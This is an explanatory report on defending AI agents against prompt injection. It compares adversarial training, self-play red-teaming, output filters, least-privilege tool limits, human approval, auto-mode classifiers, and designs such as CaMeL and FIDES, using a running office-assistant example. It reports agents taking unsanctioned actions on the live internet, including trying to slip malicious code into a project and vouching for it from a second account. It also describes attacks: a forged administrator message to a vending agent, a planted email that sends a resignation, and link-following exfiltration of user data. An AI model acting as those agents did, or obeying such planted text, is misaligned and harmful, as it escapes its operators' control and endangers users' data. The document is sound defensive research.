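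On 1,799 prompts containing text written to fool Gemini 2.0, attacks succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The training helped much less against attack programs that could adapt to Gemini 2.5. The strongest of them succeeded in 53.6% of the email tests, down from 99.8% with Gemini 2.0, and in 94.6% of the calendar tests, down from 100%. The difference may be partly because the training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Another attack program, which produced odd strings instead of fluent language, dropped from 98.6% to 0% on the same calendar tests, so the training did carry over to a new tool for some attacks.

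Combining measures worked better. In the calendar tests, putting the warning after the untrusted text cut the success rate of the strongest attack on Gemini 2.5 from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, the old model's rate was 10.8%, so most of the protection in this case came from the warning.

SecPO goes further by attacking the model while it is still in training. For every example, an attack program runs 30 rounds. In each round it proposes eight texts, tries them on the current model and keeps the best, for 240 attempts in all. SecPO also changes how the loss computes p₀. In the formula above, p₀ comes from the original model reading the attacked input. The original model often follows the attack, so keeping the new model close to it preserves part of the weakness. SecPO computes p₀ from the clean input instead, so the new model stays close to what the original would have done without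 the attack.

For Qwen3.6-27B, the two methods compare as follows:

| Measure | Original | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo attacks, fixed texts | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo attacks, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP attacks (a benchmark with strong fixed texts) | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

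Meta-SecAlign and SecPO look almost equally safe against fixed attack texts. Under adaptive attacks, Meta-SecAlign is barely better than no training, while SecPO resisted the attack in 73 of 80 cases. This result is more convincing because the training examples contained no tool calls and the adaptive attack used a different search method from the one in training. However, 80 cases is a small sample, the researchers switched off the model's reasoning mode, and they assume that the runtime always labels untrusted text correctly.

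Adversarial training takes a lot of computing power. Training a model with 8 billion parameters using SecPO took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. The researchers then reused the attacks from that run to train the larger Qwen model in seven hours on eight processors, and they have released the data so that others can do the same.

*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) is one of two other methods designed for reasoning models. A model may answer both the user and the attacker in the same response, and a single score for the whole response doesn't show which part was wrong. *SecOPD* therefore has the original model read the clean input and rate every token that the model being trained produced from the attacked input. After this training, a specially trained attack model succeeded against Qwen3.6-27B in 9.0% of cases, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. With AgentDojo's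 fixed attack texts, the rates were much closer, at 4.7% and 5.5%.

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) describes training a model so that its internal activations just before it starts to answer are the same with and without the attack. The paper compares this method with training on whole answers, using five models and single questions rather than agents. On GPT-OSS-20B, training on whole answers worked better against fixed attack texts, but adaptive attacks succeeded in 57.4% of cases, compared with 37.0% for activation training. On one small Gemma model, both methods stopped nearly all fixed attack texts, but neither withstood adaptive attacks. A developer who tested the methods only on fixed texts could therefore choose the one that is weaker against adaptive attacks.

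### Self-play

In all these methods, the attacker's skill stays the same while the model improves. In self-play, both learn. OpenAI trained GPT-Red this way, starting from GPT-5.5 and using about as much computing power as it spends on the same stage of training for a main model. One round goes like this:

1. A program picks a task, a model to attack and a goal, such as stealing a password.
2. GPT-Red may change one tool result or a few unimportant files. It tries out texts on the model, sees what happens and revises them.
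3. A check rejects attacks that a real outsider couldn't carry out.
4. The program inserts the final text, and the model continues its task.
5. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack works. The model gets one if it resists and finishes the user's task.

When GPT-Red trained against a single opponent, it tended to settle on one kind of trick. OpenAI therefore trained it against many models at once, so it had to look for the weaknesses of each. In one trial outside the training setting, it attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then used forged data to make its message to the real agent appear to come from an administrator, and the agent cut a price to $0.50. Like the forged email from Dana, this attack relied on a false claim about who sent the message.

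OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a copy of the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6, and none of the human participants' original attacks worked against it. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of attacks that used fake chains of thought, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The gains were smaller in tests where OpenAI had held back entire sets of tasks or the strongest attacks from training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in those tests, although some of the apparent failures may be grading errors.

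OpenAI ran these tests itself, mostly with the same attacker that helped train the model, which probably makes the results look better than they should. Gray Swan's higher figure for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't contradict them, because Gray Swan allows 15 attempts per case, while the 4% is an average over attempts.

### Checking the output

A program can also inspect the model's output before it has any effect. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* that this was the only single measure that withstood their attacks. They put three secrets, such as a login token, into the instructions of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack program posing as the user sent ten messages per round and used the replies to improve them. Each reply was scored from 0 to 1, with 0.3 points for every secret it contained.

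| Defence | Round in which a reply scored at least 0.9 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Phrase filter and classifier on the input | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Marks around the user's text | 84 |
| Statement that the developer outranks the user | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| All of these measures together | Not in 500 rounds |
| Output filter | Not in 500 rounds |
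| All of these measures and the output filter | Not in 500 rounds |

After 25 rounds, none of the defences had let through a reply that scored above 0.7, so a short test would have made most of them look adequate. The output filter, which blocks any reply containing a piece of the developer's instructions, let nothing through in three runs totalling 15,000 attacks. It is ordinary code, so the wording of an attack cannot change the rule it applies.

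Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model broke, but their data are slightly more favourable to these defences. Without the output filter, the combined measures let some information leak in 23 of 5,000 attacks, and the highest score was 0.1. Since one secret is worth 0.3, none of those replies contained a complete secret in plain form.

The filter's perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter and the scoring program both search for exact matches. A reply that spelled out a secret letter by letter or in code would have passed the filter and counted as no leak. The researchers acknowledge this gap. Several of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product.

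This success doesn't carry over directly to tool calls. The developer knows the three secrets in advance and can write a program that looks for them, but a wrong action has no fixed form to look for. If a stranger's email makes the office assistant book Thursday at four instead of Tuesday at ten, the `create_event` call looks normal. To catch the error, the filter would need a record of the day Dana really proposed, which is what the assistant was trying to find out. A filter could search outgoing mail for a known password, but it can't hold a list of every private sentence in the mailbox, and many of those sentences belong in a legitimate reply.

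### Can training be enough?

In December 2025, OpenAI announced a more robust version of the agent in its Atlas browser (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). It had used an automated attacker to find weaknesses. In one demonstration, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply (eWeek, *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*). OpenAI trained the new version against such attacks, but Fortune reported that it compared prompt injection to scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI still expects that finding attacks automatically, training on them and adding safeguards around the model can keep reducing the risk in practice (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*).

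Later results strengthen the case for training. SecPO cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on one model to about a ninth of its former level without making the model less useful. The low attack success rate of Claude Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test also supports training. OpenAI expects the gains from self-play to compound, since a better model can become a better attacker and so provide better training for the next model. Imperfect security is still worth having, because many criminals will look for something easier if an attack takes hundreds of attempts with feedback on each one.

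However, the same progress helps attackers, as Kurakin and colleagues found when Gemini 4 Argon successfully attacked itself. Shi and colleagues argue that nobody can list all possible attacks, so the protection training gives against unknown ones can't be measured. They consider training necessary but would never rely on it alone. OpenAI still described robustness as "far from solved" when it presented GPT-5.6.

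Most of this training also covers less than the office assistant needs. SecAlign and the methods that build on it teach a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text but not to doubt a forged sender, so they may do little against data injection. SecPO's definition of the problem also leaves out emails like Dana's, which contain some instructions the assistant should follow.

None of these developers claims that training is sufficient, so the practical disagreement is over how much more an agent should be allowed to do when its model has been trained to resist attacks. An attack success rate of 1% may be acceptable for an assistant that can only suggest a time for the user to confirm, but it is much harder to accept for one that can forward the whole mailbox.

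## Which limits on tools and permissions contain the damage?

Even a well-trained model will sometimes request the wrong tool call because it misread a date, a tool failed, or it followed instructions in untrusted text. The harm then depends on what the tools will do with that request. Many limits on tools and permissions are ordinary code, so the wording of an email can't change them, though they don't make the model more reliable. Most limits apply the security principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access it needs for its current task.

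### Less access for each task

The simplest limit is to remove tools. To answer "When did I last hear from Dana?", the office assistant needs only `read_mail`. If the runtime refuses to run `send_mail` during that request, neither an error nor a planted instruction can make the assistant send an email. Removing one of the four tools also cuts the number of possible chains of up to six calls from 5,460 to 1,092.

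The developer can also narrow the credentials, which are the keys or tokens the assistant presents to other services. A token that covers only the calendar and expires after an hour limits what a thief could do with it, and for how long. Read-only access to the live database would have stopped Replit's agent from deleting it, but read-only access doesn't stop leaks through web requests.

Even a narrow credential doesn't show the purpose of a call. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential might allow access without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take. If the assistant has a valid token for sending mail, the mail server has no way to determine whether the user wanted a particular message, so something else has to check individual calls.

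### Checks inside the tools

Strict mode makes arguments fit a declared format, and the tool can check whether the values make sense. `create_event` can reject a date in the past or an event that ends before it starts. It can also require both the date and the weekday, and reject the call if they don't match. If Dana writes "Wednesday 3/4" in early 2026, meaning 4 March, and the model reads it as 3 April, the tool can reject the call because 3 April is a Friday. The check fails if the model works out the weekday from the wrong date, since the two arguments then agree. It also can't catch a false date in a forged message.

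To prevent duplicates, the runtime can give each intended action an identifier, called an idempotency key. The mail server keeps a list of the keys it has processed. If a second call arrives with the same key after a timeout, the server returns the first result without sending another email. The key shouldn't depend on the text of the message, or a retry with a new opening line would produce a new key and a second email.

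Spending and rate caps limit the total harm even if each call looks reasonable. A $20 limit would have stopped Operator's $31 purchase of eggs. A cap on mail can also stop planted text from spreading. In a test by Greshake and colleagues, an assistant forwarded such text to its user's contacts. Suppose, as an invented example, that each infected assistant writes to 50 people and 5% of their assistants pass the text on. Every infection then causes 2.5 new ones. With a cap of three recipients, every infection causes 0.15 new ones and the spread dies out. The cap has to apply to the total across all runs in which the assistant reads the text.

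### Isolation and network access

A coding agent can write and run its own programs, so argument checks can't cover everything it might do. A sandbox limits the effects by running the agent in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, that contains only the files the task needs. If the agent runs a command that deletes everything, it deletes only a copy, and if it searches for passwords, it finds none. The security researcher Johann Rehberger recommends sandboxes for all unattended coding agents, along with restricted network access and monitoring. Willison (2026) agrees that this is the only safe way to run agents that might attract an attacker. But according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxes need a lot of maintenance because users have to configure each new capability.

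An agent in a sandbox with open internet access can still send data out and reach other people's systems. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran security tests in which agents had internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards were off. Willison reports that the institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. In the most serious one, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account to vouch for it. The attempts failed, and none involved breaking out of the sandbox, since the institute had provided the internet access.

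Limits on network access have to be precise, as a flaw in Anthropic's chat assistant shows. Its tool for opening web pages would visit only addresses that came from the user, from its search tool or from a page it had already opened. This stopped the model from adding private data to an attacker's address and then visiting it. Ayush Paul got round the limit with a site that had a link for every letter of the alphabet, each leading to another page of such links. Instructions on the site told the assistant to find the user's profile by following the letters of the user's name. The model didn't compose any of the addresses, but the links it followed spelled out the data. Eight clicks can spell any of 26⁸, or about 209 billion, combinations. Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had opened.

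### Undo

Some mistakes are harmless if someone can reverse them in time. Deleted files can go to a bin, a database can keep earlier versions, and `send_mail` can hold each message for ten minutes so the user can cancel it. In its response to the US government, Princeton University calls undo especially critical where no person checks an agent's output before it takes effect. Undo still depends on someone noticing the mistake, and it cannot take back a leaked message.

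Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) present *Agentao*, a design for an agent runtime. For actions that can't be reversed, they propose that the runtime ask for confirmation, allow cancellation where the tool supports it, and fail closed, meaning that a call does not run if the check on it breaks down. They claim no formal guarantee of safety.

### A policy for the office assistant

Suppose the user opens the email thread with Dana and types the request about next week's meeting there. The runtime then knows which thread the request concerns and can apply a small policy:

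1. `read_mail` and `find_contact` may run freely.
2. `send_mail` may write only to people already in that thread, and only once per request.
3. `create_event` may add events only to the user's own calendar, without inviting guests.
4. The runtime blocks everything else and gives the model the reason.

The runtime takes the list of addresses from the mail server before the model reads anything, so a forged message can't add to it. The runtime also has to set the thread in advance. If the policy allowed replies in any thread, a stranger could receive mail just by starting one.

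The accident is the lost reply described earlier, in which the mail server sends the confirmation but the runtime gets a timeout. The attack is the stranger's email that mentions Dana. The table also includes variations on both and one legitimate call.

| What the assistant tries to do | Cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Send the confirmation again after a timeout | Accident | Blocked |
| Write to a different Dana from the address book | Accident | Blocked |
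| Enter the meeting on the wrong day | Accident | Allowed |
| Forward the latest mail to an outside address | Attack | Blocked |
| Invite the attacker to the meeting | Attack | Blocked |
| Tell Dana that the user has cancelled | Attack | Allowed |
| Copy a private message into the reply to Dana's team | Attack | Allowed |
| Write to Priya because Dana asked for her | Legitimate request | Blocked |

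The policy prevents the duplicate only if the runtime counts attempts. If it counted reported successes, the first message wouldn't count and the second would go out. Counting attempts also means that when a message really fails, the assistant can't try again and has to tell the user.

The policy prevents the worst outcomes, because the assistant can no longer email an outsider unless the attacker is in the thread. But it doesn't check whether a message is true. If planted text makes the assistant tell Dana that the meeting is off, the one-message limit prevents the assistant from sending a correction in the same run. The policy also doesn't restrict the final answer, so the assistant can still give the user false information.

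### Rules written for each request

A fixed policy has to suit every request. The one above blocks mail to Priya, but allowing mail to the whole address book would let more attacks through. Several systems therefore have a language model write the rules for each request, while ordinary code enforces them.

*Contextual Agent Security* (2025) presents one such system, Conseca, which generates the rules from the user's request, the tools' documentation and context that the developer trusts, so a stranger's email can't influence them. If a call breaks a rule, Conseca returns a reason, and the agent can propose something else or ask the user. The agent may still choose a harmful call that the rules allow. Conseca writes the rules when the request arrives, so they can't reflect anything the agent learns later, such as Dana's wish to include Priya.

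Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the rules change during the run. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

1. A model reads the request and writes a policy that allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's chat account. The model proposes to allow the tools for this. The change adds permissions, so it needs approval.
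3. The agent looks up the name of the chat account. The model proposes to allow chat messages only to that account. The change removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox. If the model falls for it and proposes to allow `send_email`, the change again needs approval, and the approver can refuse.

If P is the set of calls that the current policy allows and P′ is the set under the proposed policy, the change is safe to apply automatically when

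P′ ⊆ P,

meaning that P′ contains no call that is missing from P. Progent checks this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Without approval, the set of permitted calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink.

In tests with GPT-4o, 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still did about as much useful work. However, the system in these tests automatically approved every proposed rule change, to imitate a careless user. That removed the guarantee, so the low rates depended on the benchmarks' attack texts failing to mislead the model that writes the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also warns that hostile tool results may cause Progent's updates to loosen the rules.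 When a person reviewed the first policy and every added permission in AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the updates needed such a review.

*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the model write rules before it calls any tool, then asks the user to confirm them. The rules list permitted and forbidden commands, files and network addresses. A call that matches neither list goes to the user. A second set of rules, which no request can override, protects stored credentials and blocks some irreversible commands.

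In tests on five models, the system refused every call that would have needed approval. On average, it raised the failure rate of attacks through malicious skills from 56.7% to 86.7%. On two benchmarks with malicious tool servers, the rate rose from 62.1% to 89.5% and from 75.9% to 94.2%. The models already resisted more than 92% of the attacks planted in web pages and files, so those tests left little room for improvement.

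The agents kept 87.4% of their normal performance when the system refused all approvals and 95.1% when it allowed up to three per task. Performance fell most on web tasks, to 78.5% without approvals, because they involve many unfamiliar pages. Some of the attacks that still worked required no suspicious tool calls. For example, one malicious skill told the agent to give environmentally friendly websites a high score without reviewing them.

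### Rules learned from past runs

Agent-Sentry, a defence by Sequeira and colleagues, screens an agent's tool calls without written rules. A classifier compares the order of the calls and the sources of their arguments with past runs. Agent-Sentry then compares doubtful calls with a list of known values. If a call is still in doubt, a language model checks whether it fits the user's request.

Agent-Sentry can handle cases that a list of permitted addresses can't. In one simulated office, the user asks the agent to email a colleague called Lily in some runs, and a planted instruction tells it to email her in others. A list that includes Lily lets the attack through, but leaving her out blocks legitimate email. Agent-Sentry can block the planted request because Lily's address came from a tool result and the user never asked for an email.

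Sequeira and colleagues tested a version with hand-defined checks on recorded runs from AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn:

| Defence and test | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Sentry, tested on the runs it had learned from | 94.3% | 95.1% |
| Agent-Sentry, tested on other runs from the same benchmarks | 93.2% | 87.1% |
| Agent-Sentry, after learning only from a different data set | 95.0% | 79.1% |
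| Progent, with rules written once per agent | 88.4% | 93.7% |

The second and third rows are better guides to how Agent-Sentry would handle new requests than the first, which is the study's headline result. On the study's own, larger data set, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of harmless runs.

The main results for Progent, ClawGuard and Agent-Sentry all come from static attacks. But Sequeira and colleagues tried three wordings, and the classifier-based version blocked 90.8% to 92.3% of the attacks with each. Shi and colleagues also report that Progent substantially weakened an adaptive attack in a test of users' mistakes. An attacker can't get past a fixed rule by rewording a planted text, but can look for a harmful call that the rule allows or try to mislead a model that writes, updates or applies the rules. For instance, Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that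 a fake invoice that looks real could get past their judge.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a simpler test, which builds on the lethal trifecta. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- A: It processes untrusted input.
- B: It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
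- C: It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not run on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to find another reliable check. Property C is broader than the outward communication in the trifecta, because it covers any side effect. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like the one for Dana's meeting:

| Properties kept | Meta's change to the assistant | Harm that can remain |
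|---|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | An attacker takes over a trusted sender's account |
| A and C | It has no sensitive data or systems | It sends spam or makes false bookings |
| A and B | It writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | It gives false information to the user or to a trusted recipient |

Willison at first welcomed the rule, then objected to Meta's diagram, which marks the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change things as safe. He argues that this combination can do harm even without private data. Posting as simonw (2025) in the Hacker News discussion *New prompt injection papers*, he added that an exception for this pair would undermine the rule's simplicity.

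Suppose an assistant manages a public booking page, and a planted message makes it cancel everyone's appointments. The rule allows this assistant unless the calendar counts as a sensitive system. Meta could say that it does, because people rely on it, and that the assistant therefore had all three properties. But then few useful side effects would fall outside property B, and the rule would permit much less than it seems to. Meta says the rule is meant to prevent the most serious results of prompt injection. It doesn't cover agents' own mistakes or false statements in their answers, and it can fail if a user confirms a warning without thinking.

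### Human approval

The Rule of Two, Progent and ClawGuard all rely on a person to approve some actions. That person needs accurate information, which the approval prompts in the tests by Choi and colleagues often didn't provide. An approval prompt is more reliable if ordinary code fills it in from the tool call. For `send_mail`, it could show the full address, the text, and whether the user has ever written to the recipient. The prompt should not use the model's description, which may repeat the attacker's claim.

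People may approve even an accurate prompt without reading it. Claude Code used to ask before every command and file change. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, quotes an early Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports 97%. These figures alone don't prove carelessness, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything.

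An experiment commissioned by Anthropic is stronger evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports that the share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful.

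People may review better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Many of these rejections probably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they suggest that people read the plans.

Anthropic responded by handing most of the approvals to a model. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in March in which a classifier checks actions before they run. This became the default for most individual and team plans on 14 August. In Anthropic's comparison, the classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that the classifier still misses 11%. If an attacker got an agent to attempt ten such commands and the classifier's errors were independent, at least one would get through 69% of the time.

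The classifier does worse when a request is less clear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an earlier version of auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped in a test of 128 ambiguous scenarios. Some of those actions got past it because they were file edits. This is compatible with Anthropic's result, because Anthropic's test used clearly dangerous commands.

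Auto mode can also hinder the response to an attack. Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, which worked in most of his attempts, hid the harmful code in a downloaded archive. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command.

Fewer permission prompts also mean an agent can do more before anyone checks its actions. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That saves users time but makes sandboxes, caps and undo more important.

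### Defaults and official guidance

Released agents apply some of these limits automatically. Claude's web tool restricts which addresses it opens, Replit separates development databases from live ones, and OpenAI designed Operator to ask before a purchase. According to Hyrax, Claude Code now relies on its classifier by default, although Enterprise customers and API developers have to turn auto mode on themselves. Claude Code's built-in sandbox offers stronger protection but takes more effort to set up. Users can also turn off all permission prompts with a setting whose name begins with "dangerously".

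Official advice mostly follows the principle of least privilege. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, includes tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* for 2026. It also advises developers not to give agents more autonomy than they need. In its warning about prompt injection, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre likewise recommends limiting the damage a model can do when an injection succeeds.

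The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, has asked researchers and companies how to secure agents, including through technical controls, limits on the environments where agents run, and ways to undo agents' actions. Princeton researchers replied in March 2026 that NIST's existing security frameworks deal with attackers but don't fully cover harm from agents that are merely unreliable. They recommend that an agent meet set reliability thresholds in tests before it moves from a sandbox to real use, and that its operators repeat the tests regularly, because a model update can make an agent less reliable even when it improves accuracy.

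## Can an agent be built so that untrusted text cannot choose its actions?

A policy for the office assistant limits which calls can run, but the model still chooses among the permitted calls after reading untrusted text. Some designs keep that text from influencing the choice. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the aim that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. These designs assume that planted text can fool the model, so they restrict what the agent can do after reading it and don't rely on the model to recognise an attack.

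Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so their designs deliberately prevent agents from doing arbitrary tasks.

### Six designs

Five of their six designs run roughly from the most to the least restrictive:

| Design | What the office assistant can still do | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Open Dana's latest message for the user | Nothing through the assistant, because the model never reads it |
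| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each message and returns only a simple value, such as yes or no | List the messages that propose a time | Falsify the answer about its own message |
| Plan-then-execute: the model fixes the list of calls before it reads anything | Read Dana's mail, create an event and confirm to Dana | Change the day or the wording of the confirmation |
| Two models: one plans and calls tools, the other reads untrusted text and has no tools | The same, but it can also choose later calls as it goes | Change the values that the second model extracts |
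| Code-then-execute: the model writes a whole program in advance | The same, with conditions and loops | Change values, or steer the program into a branch it already contains |

The sixth design, context minimisation, guards against harmful text in the user's own request. After the model has translated the request into, say, a database query, the runtime removes the request from the context so that the harmful text can't affect the answer.

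Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023, with a "privileged" model that plans and a "quarantined" model that reads untrusted text. If the quarantined model finds an address in a message, the runtime stores it under a name such as `$VAR$`. The privileged model can then ask to send a message to `$VAR$` without seeing the address, which an ordinary program fills in when the call runs.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to remain almost as useful under the last three designs, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on untrusted data. Dana's wish to include Priya is an exception.

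### CaMeL and Dana's meeting

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, is a working version of code-then-execute. For the request about Dana's team, the privileged model might write this program (simplified here):

```
mails   = read_mail("Dana")
slot    = ask_reader("Which day and hour does Dana propose?", mails)
address = find_contact("Dana")
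create_event("Meeting with Dana's team", slot.day, slot.hour)
send_mail(address, "Confirmed:", slot.day, slot.hour)
```

The run then goes like this:

1. The privileged model writes the program from the user's request and the tool descriptions alone.
2. An interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the code line by line, runs `read_mail` and stores the messages. The privileged model doesn't see them.
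3. `ask_reader` passes the messages to the quarantined model, which returns a day and an hour in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. `slot` came from the mailbox, where strangers can write, and `address` came from the address book.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. For `send_mail`, the policy might require that the recipient come from the user or the address book, and that the recipient be entitled to read the data in the message.

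Suppose the search also returns the stranger's email with the instruction to forward the latest mail. The quarantined model may well follow the instruction, but it has no tools, its answer goes into the fields for a day and an hour, and the program has no line that forwards mail. The stranger can still use the email to make the assistant book the wrong day.

This program can't invite Priya either. The privileged model could have planned for extra guests by including a branch that checks whether Dana names anyone and, if so, looks up the address. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that untrusted data can then determine which existing branch runs but can't add a new one. The policy must still specify whether the assistant may invite someone whose name came from an email.

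Two later papers criticise details of CaMeL's design. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, whose flexible features make it hard to prove how information flows, and suggests a simpler special-purpose language. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL's policies check only the current step, so they are poorly suited to rules about a whole run, such as a limit of one message per request.

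### What CaMeL costs

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini. None of the attacks succeeded, compared with 30.7% against the same model without a defence. But without attacks, CaMeL completed only 30.0% of the tasks, while the undefended agent completed 63.5%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports almost the same result from an adapted version of CaMeL's released code. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 29 of 97 harmless tasks.

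These figures may be too pessimistic. Both come from developers of competing systems, who have less reason to tune CaMeL than their own. GPT-4o mini is also a small model, and CaMeL requires it to write a correct program without seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's loss of usefulness on AgentDojo as comparatively modest, although one of them, Ilia Shumailov, helped develop CaMeL.

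CaMeL also uses more computation than an undefended agent. In the test by Wen and colleagues, it consumed 6.09 million tokens, about seven times the undefended agent's 0.82 million. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a smaller difference with GPT-4o. On the median task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. The tasks that use the most tokens have little effect on a median, which may explain part of the gap between the two results. *ToolFence* (2026) attributes the extra computation to long programs, retries after errors, and additional calls to the quarantined model.

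### Labels for trust and secrecy

Information-flow control labels data by origin and secrecy, carries the labels through every step, and blocks calls that the labels forbid. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that applies this method to an agent that still chooses its calls one at a time.

Each piece of data has two labels. One says whether it is trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the more restrictive label wins:

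- The result is trusted only if x and y are both trusted.
- readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y), so only people who may read both may read the result.

Suppose the assistant reads a message from Dana, which the user and Dana may read, and one from a stranger, which the user and the stranger may read. Both are untrusted. The context is now untrusted, and its list of readers has shrunk to

{user, Dana} ∩ {user, stranger} = {user}.

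The stranger's message tells the assistant to forward Dana's mail, and the model obeys by requesting `send_mail` with the stranger's address. Two policies block the call. One allows calls with side effects only if nothing untrusted influenced them. The other allows mail to be sent only to people on the list of readers, and the stranger isn't on it. The runtime applies both policies to the labels, so the stranger gains nothing by rewording the instruction.

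The same two rules block the confirmation to Dana. FIDES reduces this problem by putting an untrusted result into a variable whenever reading it would make the context's labels more restrictive. The planning model sees only the variable's name, so its context remains trusted. A policy can then require a trusted recipient for `send_mail` while allowing untrusted text in the body. If the quarantined model extracts the time using only Dana's message, Dana is allowed to read the result, so the confirmation can go out.

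Some tasks depend on what a message says, such as creating an event only if one of the latest emails contains a meeting request. The planning model can then send the quarantined model a question with a restricted set of answers. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker one bit of influence, and a choice among eight options gives three bits, which is too little to hold an instruction. The attacker can still make the answer wrong. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable for `create_event`.

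Labels can prevent accidents too. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered mail. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't entitled to see the figures yet, has asked about them. An agent that has read both messages isn't allowed to reply to Marco on its own, because only Alex is allowed to read data derived from both. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the reply could have gone out automatically.

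### How much usefulness FIDES keeps

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent and none on FIDES with its policies on. With the policies off, 21 succeeded, so hiding text in variables isn't enough protection when the planning model can open them.

The zero is partly due to the labelling. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a developer doesn't know in advance which fields attacks will use.

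The next table shows the share of tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack. "Labels only" is an ordinary agent with the same kind of policies but no variables.

| Setting | Tasks in which the right calls depend on what the agent reads | No defence | Labels only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
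| Chat | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

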